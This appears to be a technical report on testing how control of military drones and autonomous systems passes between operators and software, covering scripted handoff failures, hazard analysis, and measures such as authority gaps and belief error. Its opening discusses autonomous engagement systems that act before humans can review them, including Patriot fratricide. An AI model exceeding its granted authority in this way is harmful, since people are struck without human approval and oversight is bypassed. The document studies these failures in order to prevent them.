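In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. He argues that if the system finishes an action before a human can review it, it has in practice acted without authority. He proposes checking permission outside the AI, so that an enemy who deceives the AI can't bypass its limits. Before a serious action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if it received no authorisation. Low-stakes actions would need less human involvement.

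In the truck strike, the check could tie the permission to one crew, one target and an expiry time, so South's release command would fail until the commander renewed the permission. The renewal would also give South a chance to mention the clinic.

But keeping the Patriot launchers on standby already served as a lock outside the engagement software, since it made holding fire the default. The lock failed because the order that opened it seemed to mean something else. A better lock would open only on a command that unmistakably means "fire". Aborting by default also carries a risk when a missile is incoming, as the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot showed.

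Annett and Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that final human approval of a strike comes too late, because the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little real choice. They want developers to build the commander's intent into the software as limits and priorities that shape every step before that approval.

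A built-in limit would have a clear advantage in a handoff because it stays with the drone. If the software blocked weapon release near a clinic, the rule would apply to South even if North forgot to mention it. However, the Patriot software was arguably following its commanders' intent on 2 April, which was to stop ballistic missiles from hitting troops, but it was using wrong information. The Tornado case supports Annett and Giordano more strongly, since the inquiry found that the software should have had narrower criteria for recognising a missile from the start.

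Their proposal is still abstract because the article describes control as a weighting function over fast and slow changes in the system's behaviour but doesn't work through an engagement. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) is more concrete. It proposes mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, and decision logs that others can audit. A change of controller could count as such a threshold. With working recorders, logs would have been valuable in 2003.

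### A missile test over the Mojave Desert

These questions now apply to the drones that will fly beside crewed fighters. On 1 December, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that General Atomics' YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet in the same programme as the YFQ-44A, had fired an AIM-120 missile in a US Air Force test. The drone fired at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert.

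The published summary gives the weapon, the target and the location, but not who authorised the release or whether a person or the software sent the command. The article is also tagged "semiautonomous". In Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but the news tag may only describe how the drone flies.

A digital target suits a first test because nobody is at risk if the missile goes astray. But the test provides little evidence about identification, because the organisers supplied the target. To establish who was responsible for the shot, the Air Force would have to publish who or what controlled each of the five steps, and when. If control passed between a ground crew and a fighter pilot during the flight, it would also have to say which of them had permission to fire when the missile left the bay.

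## Writing transfers of control into human-in-the-loop trials

A trial can establish who controlled each step of a mission if its organisers plan the transfers of control and record them. Scripting failed handoffs is more efficient than waiting for them to happen by chance. If 1% of handoffs go wrong, a trial with 50 of them has a 61% chance of containing no failures. Scripting also ensures that every crew meets the failure under the same conditions.

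### From a mishap to a test event

Past mishaps are a good source of failures to script into trials. The US Range Commanders Council's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishap Taxonomy for Range Safety Reviews* (2016) collects drone mishaps for people who review the safety of tests. Handoffs between stations account for 47% of the mishaps it attributes to multiple sources of control. In one, a drone was returning on battery power after its alternators had failed, and the crew had switched off unneeded equipment to save the battery. When the landing station took control, all the equipment came back on. The battery ran out on the approach and the drone crashed.

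A test team can turn this into a repeatable event by filling in eight fields. The numbers in the example are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Direction of transfer | From the mission station to the landing station |
| Trigger | The drone is 12 minutes from the runway |
| Announced or silent | Announced by radio |
| Starting settings of both sides | Unneeded equipment off at the mission station, on at the landing station |
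| Concurrent mission event | Air traffic control orders a new heading just as control passes |
| Time budget | 6 minutes |
| Correct response | Switch the equipment off again, or land somewhere nearer |
| Condition for stopping the run | The equipment has been on for 6 minutes |

The time budget comes from the battery. Suppose it lasts 24 minutes with the equipment off and 8 minutes with it on. If the equipment stays on for t minutes of the 12-minute flight, the drone reaches the runway only if

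t/8 + (12 − t)/24 ≤ 1

which gives t ≤ 6. After six minutes the drone can no longer reach the runway, so the run can stop.

The team should write down the correct response before the first run. Otherwise scorers may be tempted to accept whatever a confident crew did. The team should also allow for more than one correct response, as with the nearer landing site here.

Other mishaps in the collection convert just as easily.

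| What happened | How to script it |
|---|---|
| A crew warned the next crew by text chat about a faulty attitude source, which tells the drone which way up it is. The next crew thought the drone would reject the source by itself, and the drone went out of control | Degrade one source, have the outgoing crew report it by chat, and see whether the incoming crew uses it |
| A receiving crew didn't follow the checklist and accidentally set the drone to emergency mode, which opened its parachute. The two stations had no direct communication | Cut the voice link before the handoff and start the receiving station in emergency mode |
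| A backup station had left its transmitter on. It took control without knowing it when buildings blocked the main station's signal | Block the main station's signal while the drone is taxiing, with the backup transmitter on |

### Finding the transfers worth testing

A collection of mishaps contains only failures that have already happened. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, look for others while a system is still being designed. Their method has five steps:

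1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes.
2. Mark every point where an arrow crosses from one lane to another.
3. Apply a general list of failure types at each crossing.
4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace its causes back through the diagram and its effects forward.

Their example is an invented airport where software recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller. They find that the recommendation might change too often or take too long for the controller to understand. A recommendation that takes too long to understand could lead the controller either to ignore the software or to follow it blindly.

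Larwood and colleagues don't apply the method to transfers of control, but it fits them well. For a handoff between two drone operators, the lanes would be the old operator, the drone's software and the new operator. The arrows cross five times:

- The old operator offers the drone.
- The software shows the offer to the new operator.
- The new operator accepts.
- The software tells the old operator who has control.
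- The software tells the new operator who has control.

Their list of failure types includes questions about the machine's output, such as whether a small change in input can cause a large change in output. This is useful to ask about software that assigns a drone to whichever operator is less busy. If the operators' workloads are nearly equal, the drone could pass back and forth between them.

For the operators' own actions, a better list comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of finding hazards by examining who controls what. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives its four types of unsafe control action. Applied to the new operator's acceptance, they suggest these events:

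| Type of failure | At the "accept" crossing | Test event |
|---|---|---|
| The action is missing | The operator never accepts | Make an urgent radio call as the offer appears |
| The action is itself unsafe | The operator accepts the wrong drone | Offer one of two drones with similar names |
| Wrong time or order | The operator accepts after the offer has lapsed | Delay the offer on its way to the screen |
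| Too long or too short | The acceptance lapses before the first command | Give the operator a complicated map to study after accepting |

The last row would have exposed the ten-second rule in the invented drone software described earlier. Five crossings and four failure types give 20 candidates, too many to test with real crews. Tracing each failure's effects forward helps to choose among them, because a failure that the next step always corrects can wait.

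Some evidence suggests that this kind of analysis finds handoff problems. The Department of Defense describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023), in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun its flight test. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handoff procedures between the human and the automation were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a person might not have been safe. The case study can't show how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident. The method of Larwood and colleagues has less support so far because they demonstrate it only on the invented airport.

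### What should start the transfer?

A script can start a transfer at a set time, when the mission reaches a certain state, or when the operator's measured workload crosses a threshold.

Triggering the transfer at a set time is easiest to program, but it doesn't guarantee that every crew will be in the same situation. If one crew flies at 50 m/s and another at 60 m/s, their drones are 6 kilometres apart after ten minutes. One may be over the target while the other is still on its way. Crews also learn to expect a transfer that always comes at the same minute.

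Triggers based on the mission's state keep the situation the same and let the time vary. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a civil driving experiment at Delft University of Technology, combined a fixed situation with a random wait. Participants did a memory task while a simulated car drove itself. The request to take over came at random 30 to 60 seconds later, always when the car was 7 seconds from a collision ahead. Each participant went through nine takeovers, so the random wait helped keep them from guessing when the request would come.

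A crew may never reach the chosen state, for instance because it flies around the trigger area. The script then needs a fallback, such as starting the transfer at minute 15 and marking the run as different.

Workload triggers are the least repeatable. One crew might have five transfers and another none. The crews with the most transfers would be those already struggling, so comparing them with crews that had few would make transfers look more harmful than they are. Measurement noise also causes false triggers. Suppose the threshold is 70 points, the operator's true workload is a steady 65, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. A single reading crosses the threshold 16% of the time, and at least one in ten independent readings does so 82% of the time. Averaging several readings reduces false triggers but delays real ones.

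If the system in service will use a workload trigger, the trial has to include it. The organisers can then run crews in pairs, with one crew getting transfers when its own workload is high and the other getting them at the same moments, whatever its own workload. Because the number and timing of transfers are the same for both crews, a difference between them is more likely to come from matching the transfers to workload.

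### A script for one drone and two operators

Suppose a force wants to know whether announcing a transfer helps operators cope with mismatched settings. Two operators in a simulator each supervise three drones. During the test event, a truck appears on the camera of one of the first operator's drones. Just afterward, software moves that drone to the second operator to balance their workloads.

The setting that may differ is the height stored at the second station. It is either 1,500 metres, the drone's current height, or 1,200 metres. Crossing this with an announced or silent transfer gives a 2×2 design with four conditions:

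- A: announced, with matching heights
- B: announced, with mismatched heights
- C: silent, with matching heights
- D: silent, with mismatched heights

The event list is the same for all four, apart from the height and the announcement.

| Seconds from transfer | Event |
|---|---|
| −120 | The drone starts a search leg at 1,500 m under the first operator |
| −30 | Another drone asks the second operator for a new route |
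| −5 | A truck comes into the search drone's view, which triggers the transfer |
| 0 | Control passes. In A and B, both consoles sound a tone and name the drone. In C and D, only the status line changes |
| 0 to 30 | In B and D, the drone descends at 5 m/s |
| 30 | In B and D, an uncorrected drone reaches 1,350 m, the lowest safe height over a ridge. The simulator holds it there and records a failure |
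| 90 | The event ends |

The time budget is (1,500 − 1,350) / 5 = 30 seconds. In that time, the second operator should order the drone to follow the truck and make sure the commanded height is 1,500 metres. In a silent run, the first operator may notice the change and warn the second. This is also a good outcome, but the observers should record it separately because it depends on the operators sitting within earshot of each other.

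The status line stays accurate in every condition. If it were wrong, the trial would test a broken display instead of a silent transfer.

Testing the two factors together can reveal a problem that separate tests would miss. Suppose the correct response takes 8 seconds on average in A, 12 in B and 15 in C. Mismatched heights then seem to add 4 seconds and silence another 7, so we would expect 19 seconds in D. If D actually takes 28, the average crew has 2 seconds to spare instead of 11.

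### Order, practice and surprise

Crews improve with practice, so each condition should come first, second, third and fourth equally often. Four orders achieve this: A B D C, B C A D, C D B A and D A C B. Each condition also comes directly after each of the others exactly once, which evens out any effect of the previous event.

Crews would recognise the event if they saw the same ridge and truck four times, so the script also needs four different maps. Gomaa and colleagues had a similar problem in their study of warning displays, so they used two driving routes and varied which one participants drove first. The second route had a similar mix of roads to the first, in reverse order. In the drone trial, combining the four orders of conditions with four orders of maps takes 16 crews, so that every combination of condition, map and position occurs exactly once. A larger trial would use 32 or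 48 crews, depending on how small a difference it has to detect.

Dummy transfers, in which nothing goes wrong, keep crews from expecting a problem at every handoff. With 26 dummies and four test events, only 3 of 30 transfers (B, C and D) are unusual. Some trucks should also appear without a transfer, so that crews can't predict the event from seeing a truck.

Even so, one unusual transfer in ten is far more than a crew should meet in service. Lowering the rate to one in a hundred would take 300 transfers, or 15 hours at one every three minutes. A crew can also be surprised only once, because after a silent transfer it will probably watch the status line more closely. The organisers should therefore analyse each crew's first test event on its own as well, though with 16 crews only four meet each condition first. If surprise is the main question, each crew should meet only one condition,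 which requires four times as many crews for the same number of events.

Crews should know beforehand that the trial may include faults, but not which ones or when. Telling them afterwards what the script contained is fair to them, and they often respond with useful explanations of what they thought was happening.

### Six flights in STARSKY

A recent air force experiment illustrates why the order matters. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer et al., 2026) describes STARSKY, a simulator for studying how pilots and AI share control. The researchers come from the company Thales, the French air force academy's research centre and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

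The participant flies a simulated Rafale fighter on a mission with several ground targets, a refuelling in flight, missile defences and no-fly zones. There are two ten-minute training sessions. The researchers then fit sensors that measure heart activity, breathing and oxygen levels in the front of the brain, and record five minutes at rest for comparison. Six flights follow, two in each of three modes:

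- In reference mode, the pilot flies without help.
- In manual mode, the pilot can switch on a simplified autopilot for height and heading.
- In dynamic mode, an AI recommends taking over height and heading, and the pilot accepts or refuses.

The mission stays the same, but map coordinates, call signs and radio frequencies change between flights. After each flight, the participant fills in questionnaires on workload, stress and situational awareness.

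| Average result | Reference | Manual | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Time (minutes) | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that the AI's help improves performance and reduces workload. Practice could explain part of this, because they list the flights in a single order: reference, manual, dynamic, then the same again. The average position in that order is 4.5 for dynamic flights and 2.5 for reference flights. If pilots gained 5 percentage points with each flight, practice alone would account for 10 of the 24 points by which dynamic mode outperformed reference mode. Reversing the order for the last three flights would have given every mode the same average position. Paul and colleagues also don't report the number of participants, so it isn't clear how reliable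 the averages are.

The experiment tests only easy handoffs, because the pilot agreed to every transfer in dynamic mode and none was silent. STARSKY's design also includes an automatic mode in which the AI takes control under preset criteria, but the results don't cover it. A natural next experiment would compare that mode with and without a warning. Paul and colleagues suggest transition warnings and the share of takeovers as further measures.

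### Who owns a simulated drone?

Large military simulations often join several simulators, which must agree on which one calculates each vehicle's movements. A common standard for this is the High Level Architecture (HLA), or IEEE 1516. Under HLA, at most one simulator at a time owns each attribute of a simulated object, such as a drone's position, and only the owner may update it. The owner can offer the attribute to other simulators, another simulator can ask for it, or the owner can give it up unconditionally, leaving it unowned.

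HLA ownership determines which computer does the calculating, not whose commands the drone obeys, so it can't model control authority on its own. If both operators' consoles send commands to the same drone simulator, ownership never changes during the handoff. The test team should therefore give the drone a separate attribute for the controlling station and log every change to it. If the real system can briefly obey two stations at once, that attribute must be able to hold two names, because the one-owner rule would otherwise make an overlap impossible.

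A simulated transfer can also be faster and more reliable than a real one. Suppose a handoff needs three messages. On a network inside one building, they might take a few milliseconds in total, with none lost. Over a satellite link with a half-second delay each way, they take 1.5 seconds. If each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, about 27% of handoffs need at least one repeat. A crew trained and tested in the simulator would never have seen a handoff stall. The team can fix this by delaying and dropping simulated messages, including the status messages that tell operators who has control, to match recordings from the real link.

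### A hidden experimenter

When the automation doesn't exist yet, a trial can use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden experimenter plays its part. Participants think that software is flying a drone and asking them to take over, but the experimenter is doing both from the next room. A force can then find out whether a handoff procedure makes sense before paying to program it.

However, a person is less consistent than software. If the experimenter's timing varies by a second either way, a five-second budget can last anywhere from four to six seconds. A sympathetic experimenter may also wait a little longer for a crew that is struggling. It helps if the experimenter only chooses the behaviour and software carries it out on a fixed schedule. Even then, the method can't reveal faults in the real automation, such as a timer that nobody told the crew about.

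For trials with real software, the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends a test interface that lets testers change sensor readings, inject software faults and override control algorithms. Testers can use the same interface to trigger a silent disengagement at a chosen moment. The crew must not be able to see the interface from their seats.

### Safety pilots and other third parties

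The guidebook also recommends starting mostly with simulated people and equipment, then gradually adding real operators and vehicles. Developers can first try new autonomy software on a well-understood substitute, which can be anything from a foam hobby aircraft to the X-62A, a modified F-16.

Live trials usually need a safety pilot, either in the aircraft or, as on the Orca's flight, on the ground with a separate controller. This adds a third party to a two-party handoff, so control can pass to someone the script doesn't mention.

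Crews may take more risks or react more slowly when they know a safety pilot will save them. And once the safety pilot takes over, the trial can't show whether the crew would have recovered on their own. Suppose crews correct a mismatch in 28 of 40 live runs and the safety pilot takes over in the other 12. The crews' true failure rate could be anything from 0% to 30%, depending on how many of those 12 would have recovered. The 12 runs shouldn't all be counted as failures, or as successes just because nothing crashed.

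The organisers can agree on a height or distance at which the safety pilot will normally step in, while leaving the pilot free to act sooner. They should record each intervention as a transfer of control, with its time and reason. They can also replay the situation in a simulator from the moment the pilot stepped in, to see how often other crews recover.

Automatic safety systems raise the same issue. The guidebook describes runtime assurance, software that surrounds the automation under test and can steer the vehicle to safety. Many test drones also carry a flight termination system, which ends the flight by stopping the engine or opening a parachute. The Range Commanders Council lists a drone that was lost after receiving a termination command from another range, where people were testing a different vehicle on the ground. Another was set to end its flight if the safety transmitter stopped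 transmitting, and it destroyed itself when the transmitter paused for a moment. A team that logged only its two control stations would have had trouble explaining either loss.

Some live trials avoid much of the danger through their choice of setting. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a civil study, five participants took over a real autonomous vessel in a sheltered Norwegian harbour. Each played a captain responsible for ten ferries from a control centre on shore. When one vessel had a problem, the participant watched it and took control from a remote driving station if necessary. Apparently only one of the ten was real, which is an inexpensive way to make an operator responsible for a fleet. Because the study had only five participants and relied mainly on interviews, it could find problems in the handover but not measure how common they are.

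The Range Commanders Council describes a test in which a planned transfer to automation led to the loss of a drone. The team wanted to show that one station could control two drones. It launched the first and had it climb to a holding height. It then planned to switch the station's link to the second drone, leaving the first to circle by itself at a preset lost-link point. As the second drone took off, the crew realised that someone had entered the latitude wrongly by 10 degrees, which put the point 600 miles away. The first drone flew out of radio range before the team could reconnect, crossed a neighbouring country and crashed into the sea.

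The transfer itself worked as planned, since the drone took over its own navigation when it lost the link. The lost-link point belongs under starting settings in the template. A second person could have checked the point against the map before takeoff, and the team could have made the switch only after seeing the drone complete one circle.

### What test guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) requires planners to include developmental tests in which actual operators carry out complete scenarios in a controlled environment. These tests are meant to collect data on the interface between people and the system before operational testing begins.

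The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Programmes must have a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. A silent disengagement would be a good test of that last requirement, but the manual's procedures don't name transfers of control, so a programme could meet them with a test in which the same operator has control throughout.

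Guidance on developmental testing has become more specific. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025) lists human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (trust that matches what the system can do) among the critical areas to test. The guidebook on autonomous systems, which followed in September, specifically addresses handoffs, calling for "clear, testable requirements and guidelines for authority, responsibility, and handoff protocols" between people and autonomous systems. It also recommends measures that account for operators' stress, workload and fatigue. However, it doesn't give a sample handoff test, and programmes are free to ignore its advice.

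In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence followed its 2022 policy on military AI with JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. The directive deals mainly with governance and assurance, so a project team would have to design its own handoff tests.

The US guidebook's scope also leaves a gap, because it excludes automatic systems without complex rules and automation that only performs tasks on human-operated systems. It probably covers neither the steering consoles of the *John S. McCain* nor the autopilot at Nagoya, although the same template would work for either.

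## Measuring how well control was handed over

Test teams need to score the transfer itself as well as the mission, because a crew can hand over badly in a scripted transfer and still avoid an accident if the drone happens to fly straight while nobody is in charge of it. Most of the scores come from comparing A (whose commands the vehicle carries out), R (who is assigned control) and B (who each participant believes has control).

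### A measure for each failure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Authority gap | Seconds in which the vehicle accepts commands from nobody |
| Control gap | The authority gap, plus the seconds in which the party with authority does not know it has it |
| Overlap | Seconds in which two parties' commands act on the same function and R names only one |
| Belief error | Share of the scoring window in which a participant's B differs from A |
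| Mismatched settings | Number of settings at the new station that would change what the vehicle is doing at the moment of transfer |
| Deviation | Greatest distance from the planned path after the transfer |
| Conflict effort | Opposing input, added up over time |

The team has to fix the length of the scoring window before the first run, because belief error is a percentage of that window. Six seconds of wrong belief is 10% of a one-minute window but 5% of a two-minute one. Reporting the error in seconds as well avoids this dependence on window length.

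Counting mismatched settings gives a camera setting the same weight as a fuel valve, so the team should separately count the settings that can destroy the aircraft. A new operator may leave the planned path for a good reason, so after a deliberate change of plan, the team should measure deviation from the new path.

For conflict effort, let u_h be the person's input and u_a the automation's. Over all the moments when the two have opposite signs,

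C = Σ |u_h| Δt

A pilot who pushes with 100 newtons for 15 seconds against an autopilot that is raising the nose scores 1,500 newton-seconds. A push of 300 newtons for 5 seconds scores the same but looks more like a quick override than a long struggle, so the team should also record the peak force and the duration. It should compare the crew's and the system's inputs by their effect on the vehicle. At Nagoya the first officer was moving the elevator while the autopilots were moving the stabiliser, so a log of the elevator alone would not have shown the conflict.

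Conflict effort is zero when an operator sends commands to a drone that no longer accepts them. Counting rejected commands catches that case.

### Putting the logs on one clock

The vehicle's log is the best source for A if it records every command, who sent it and whether the vehicle accepted it. Each station should also record its lever positions, screens and voice channels.

Comparing times from different computers can make a gap look like an overlap. Suppose the old station gives up control at 10.0 seconds and the new one gains it at 10.3. If the new station's clock is half a second behind, it records 9.8, and the two logs show an overlap of 0.2 seconds. Evaluators should therefore measure gaps and overlaps from the vehicle's log alone.

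Measuring belief error also requires the voice and screen recordings, so the recorders' clocks still have to match. The team can play a tone at the start and end of each session for every recorder to pick up, then correct for drift. A clock that runs slow by 20 parts per million loses about 0.14 seconds in two hours, which is harmless here, but a clock set by hand could be off by several seconds.

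Even perfect logs don't record what the operators believed.

### Asking people who has control

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the best-tested way to find out what operators know. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment and asks questions with right and wrong answers. For a handoff, the questions might be "Which station controls drone 2?", "Why is it descending?" and "Where will it go if the link fails now?" The experimenter can check the first answer against the drone's log.

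With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask such questions while the work continues, and also time the answers. The operator can postpone a question until they have time for it. Loft, Morrell and Huf (2013), in *Using the situation present assessment method to measure situation awareness*, tried it in a simulated submarine task in which participants decided whether to engage enemy vessels. They noted that interrupting the work can be inappropriate in some settings. Live flight is one such setting, because the aircraft cannot be paused.

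*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods using 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. One likely reason for SPAM's lower rate is that operators can look up the answer on their displays or wait until they are less busy.

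Studies disagree on how much the questions disturb people. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, and SAGAT in none of 11. But *Situation Awareness Measures for Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Loft, Bowden and colleagues, 2015) found that SAGAT slightly raised workload without harming performance, while SPAM was not disruptive. SAGAT scores helped predict performance on all three tasks, but SPAM scores did not. Knowledge of past events predicted performance better than knowledge of the present or future, so it makes sense to ask incoming operators what happened before they took over.

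Handoffs are also hard to measure because an operator who is asked "Who has drone 2?" will probably check, and may then correct the mistake the question was meant to detect. The team can mix the question in with others, but should still score the handoff only on what happened before it asked.

A freeze also measures an operator's belief at only one moment. If an operator is wrong for 6 seconds of a 60-second window, a freeze at a random time in that window has a one in ten chance of catching the mistake. With 64 freezes (16 crews and four events each), the team would catch about six mistakes and could estimate the average belief error as 10%, give or take 4 points, but it could not tell how long any one operator was wrong. Freezes at fixed times of day would catch even fewer mistakes. In the exercise described in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a questionnaire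 appeared on staff members' screens at two set times each day, a schedule that would miss nearly every one-minute handoff.

*Handover of Critical Patients in Urgent Care and Emergency Settings* describes a quicker method used in hospitals, the "shared mental model index". Staff answer five short questions straight after handing over a patient, and the score is the percentage on which they agree. The questions don't interrupt the handover, and drone crews could easily copy the method. However, operators who share a wrong belief would score 100%, so the team also has to check their answers against the vehicle's log.

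### What the other methods miss

| Method | What it adds | What it disturbs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Whether and when the operator looked at the status line | Looking is not understanding, and changing light or glasses can cause trouble |
| Expert ratings of video | Skipped checks, vague wording, hesitation | Raters may judge by the outcome if they know it |
| Workload scale after the run | The overall burden | A ten-second peak disappears into the average |
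| Workload rating during the run | How the burden rises and falls | Each rating is another interruption |
| Self-rated awareness | How confident the operator felt | Confidence can be misplaced |
| Heart rate | A continuous record without questions | It also responds to workload, and needs longer than a brief task to settle |
| A second task, such as mental arithmetic | How much capacity the operator has left | It adds to the workload it measures |

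Eye tracking is useful for studying handoffs because it runs continuously, but Moens and colleagues report that only four of ten studies comparing it with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation. It can also miss an operator's awareness of a transfer, because the operator can learn about it from a tone or a colleague without looking at anything.

Video ratings are more useful for explaining a bad score than for producing the score. Raters tend to agree less about awareness than about other skills, such as communication. At least two people should rate each video independently, and the team should end the clip before the outcome becomes clear.

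### Scoring two transfers

In this invented example, two stations, East and West, hand over drone 2 twice. West's operator is also supervising drone 4. At time zero, drone 2 stops accepting East's commands, West's console shows an offer of control, and a 60-second scoring window begins.

| Seconds | Fast transfer |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | East's operator, who has just released the drone, believes that West has it |
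| 0.5 | West's operator presses "accept", thinking it acknowledges a message about drone 4. The drone starts accepting West's commands |
| 2.0 | He orders a 10-degree right turn, meant for drone 4. Drone 2 turns |
| 26.0 | He says, "Hang on, I've been steering drone 2" |
| 30.0 | He orders drone 2 back to its path |

| Seconds | Slow transfer |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Both operators know that nobody has the drone yet |
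| 4.0 | East's operator says, "West has it", two seconds too early. West's operator answers, "Not yet" |
| 6.0 | The drone starts accepting West's commands. West's stored height is 100 metres too low, so the drone descends at 2 m/s |
| 14.0 | West's operator corrects the height |

To keep the example simple, assume that East's operator doesn't take in the answer until 6 seconds.

In the fast transfer, West's operator believes until the 26-second mark that he isn't controlling drone 2. His belief error is 26/60, or 43%. The authority gap is only 0.5 seconds, but he then holds authority without knowing it for another 25.5 seconds, so the control gap is 26 seconds. At 50 m/s, 28 seconds on the wrong heading takes the drone 50 × 28 × sin 10° = 243 metres off its path.

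In the slow transfer, the authority gap and the control gap both last 6 seconds. East's operator is wrong for 2 seconds, or 3% of the window. The drone descends 16 metres over 8 seconds.

| Score | Fast transfer | Slow transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority gap | 0.5 s | 6 s |
| Control gap | 26 s | 6 s |
| Overlap | 0 s | 0 s |
| Belief error, East | 1% | 3% |
| Belief error, West | 43% | 0% |
| Mismatched settings | 0 | 1 |
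| Deviation | 243 m | 16 m |
| Conflict effort | 0 | 0 |

Judged by the vehicle's log alone, the fast transfer looks better because its authority gap is 0.5 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the slower one. But its control gap, which also accounts for beliefs about who has control, is more than four times as long as the slower transfer's.

The belief scores are the least certain. West's operator revealed his mistake at 26 seconds but may have begun to suspect it earlier. The team can replay the recording with him afterwards and ask, although learning what happened may have changed his memory.

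### When a takeover counts as finished

The fast transfer would also score better on takeover time. An international standard, ISO 21959, measures this from the request until "the start of manual driving", but Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret this end point in two ways. Some measure until the person is physically ready, for instance with hands on the wheel or a finger on a button, and others until the first conscious input to the steering or brakes. Some papers also use "takeover time" and others "takeover reaction time" for the same measure.

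West's operator took over in 0.5 seconds by the physical definition and in 2 seconds by the other. Both times are excellent, but he didn't know which drone he was flying, even when he deliberately turned it. So neither a touch of the controls nor a conscious input shows that a person understands what they are controlling.

A better end point is the first correct action, judged against the response the team wrote down beforehand. By that measure, the fast transfer took 30 seconds and the slow one took 14. An operator can still do the right thing by habit or luck, so it helps to ask afterwards why they did it.

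### Counting takeovers

The number of takeovers depends on how long each one lasts, although it seems a simpler measure. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), a civil study of delivery robots, estimated how often people would need to step in. No person took over in this part of the study. The researchers ran navigation software on recordings of 29 scenarios, and a program flagged moments when the planned path ran into an obstacle or strayed from the route a human operator had taken. They assumed that every full takeover lasted 0.2, 1, 2 or 3 seconds.

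The versions they tested included MBRA, an older navigation program, and AURA, their own. The table converts their rates to takeovers per minute. With AURA, the person either takes over fully or sketches a path for the robot to follow.

| Assumed length | MBRA, takeovers | MBRA, time under human control | AURA, full takeovers | AURA, sketched paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 45.4 | 15.1% | 17.9 | 13.6 |
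| 1 s | 18.3 | 30.5% | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| 2 s | 12.7 | 41.6% | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 s | 9.8 | 48.1% | 5.9 | 8.5 |

As the assumed length of each takeover grows, the number of takeovers for MBRA falls by 78%, while the time under human control more than triples. The number falls because a longer takeover covers several moments that would each have caused a separate one, not because the software is any better.

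The assumption changes which version of AURA looks best. Sketching a path needs fewer interventions than full takeovers at 0.2 seconds but more at 1 second and above, although it always takes less of the person's time. According to the paper's abstract, the frequency of takeovers fell by more than 44%. This figure seems to come from a comparison at 2 seconds, in which typed instructions replaced full takeovers. The number of video frames under human control fell by 44% there, but the number of takeovers rose from 7.0 to 10.2 per minute.

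A trial should report both the number of takeovers and the total time under human control, and it should measure the length of each takeover with real operators.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a trial has 60 transfers and no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the transfers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p = 4.9%, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be almost one in twenty. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, with an upper bound of about 3/n after n transfers without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 transfers without a failure.

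Transfers by the same crew aren't independent, because a careful crew tends to be careful every time. If each crew does m transfers, and the correlation between two transfers by the same crew is ρ, then n transfers are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With six crews, ten transfers each and ρ = 0.3, the 60 transfers are worth about 16, and the upper bound rises from 5% to about 17%. If every crew always did the same thing, the trial would have only six independent results and the bound would be 39%.

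Measuring the same crew for more hours can't show whether its results are typical of other crews. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* (Michailovs, 2019) describes an Australian experiment with 16 teams of novices but only one of experts. However carefully the researchers measured the expert team, they could not separate what is typical of experts from what was peculiar to those six people.

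The simplest valid analysis summarizes each crew's results as one number, such as its median time to the first correct action, and compares these numbers across crews. When every crew uses both consoles, the team can compare each crew's results on one console with its results on the other. A mixed-effects model, which gives each crew its own baseline, uses more of the data but needs more assumptions.

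Average transfer times can hide slow transfers that miss the time budget. Suppose every transfer on console 1 takes 5 seconds, while on console 2 nine out of ten take 3.5 seconds and the tenth takes 18. Console 2 has a slightly better average, 4.95 seconds, but with a 12-second budget it fails one time in ten and console 1 never fails. The team should compare the share of transfers that miss the budget, as well as a high percentile of transfer time, such as the 95th. This takes more data than comparing averages, since the slowest 5% of 20 transfers is a single transfer.

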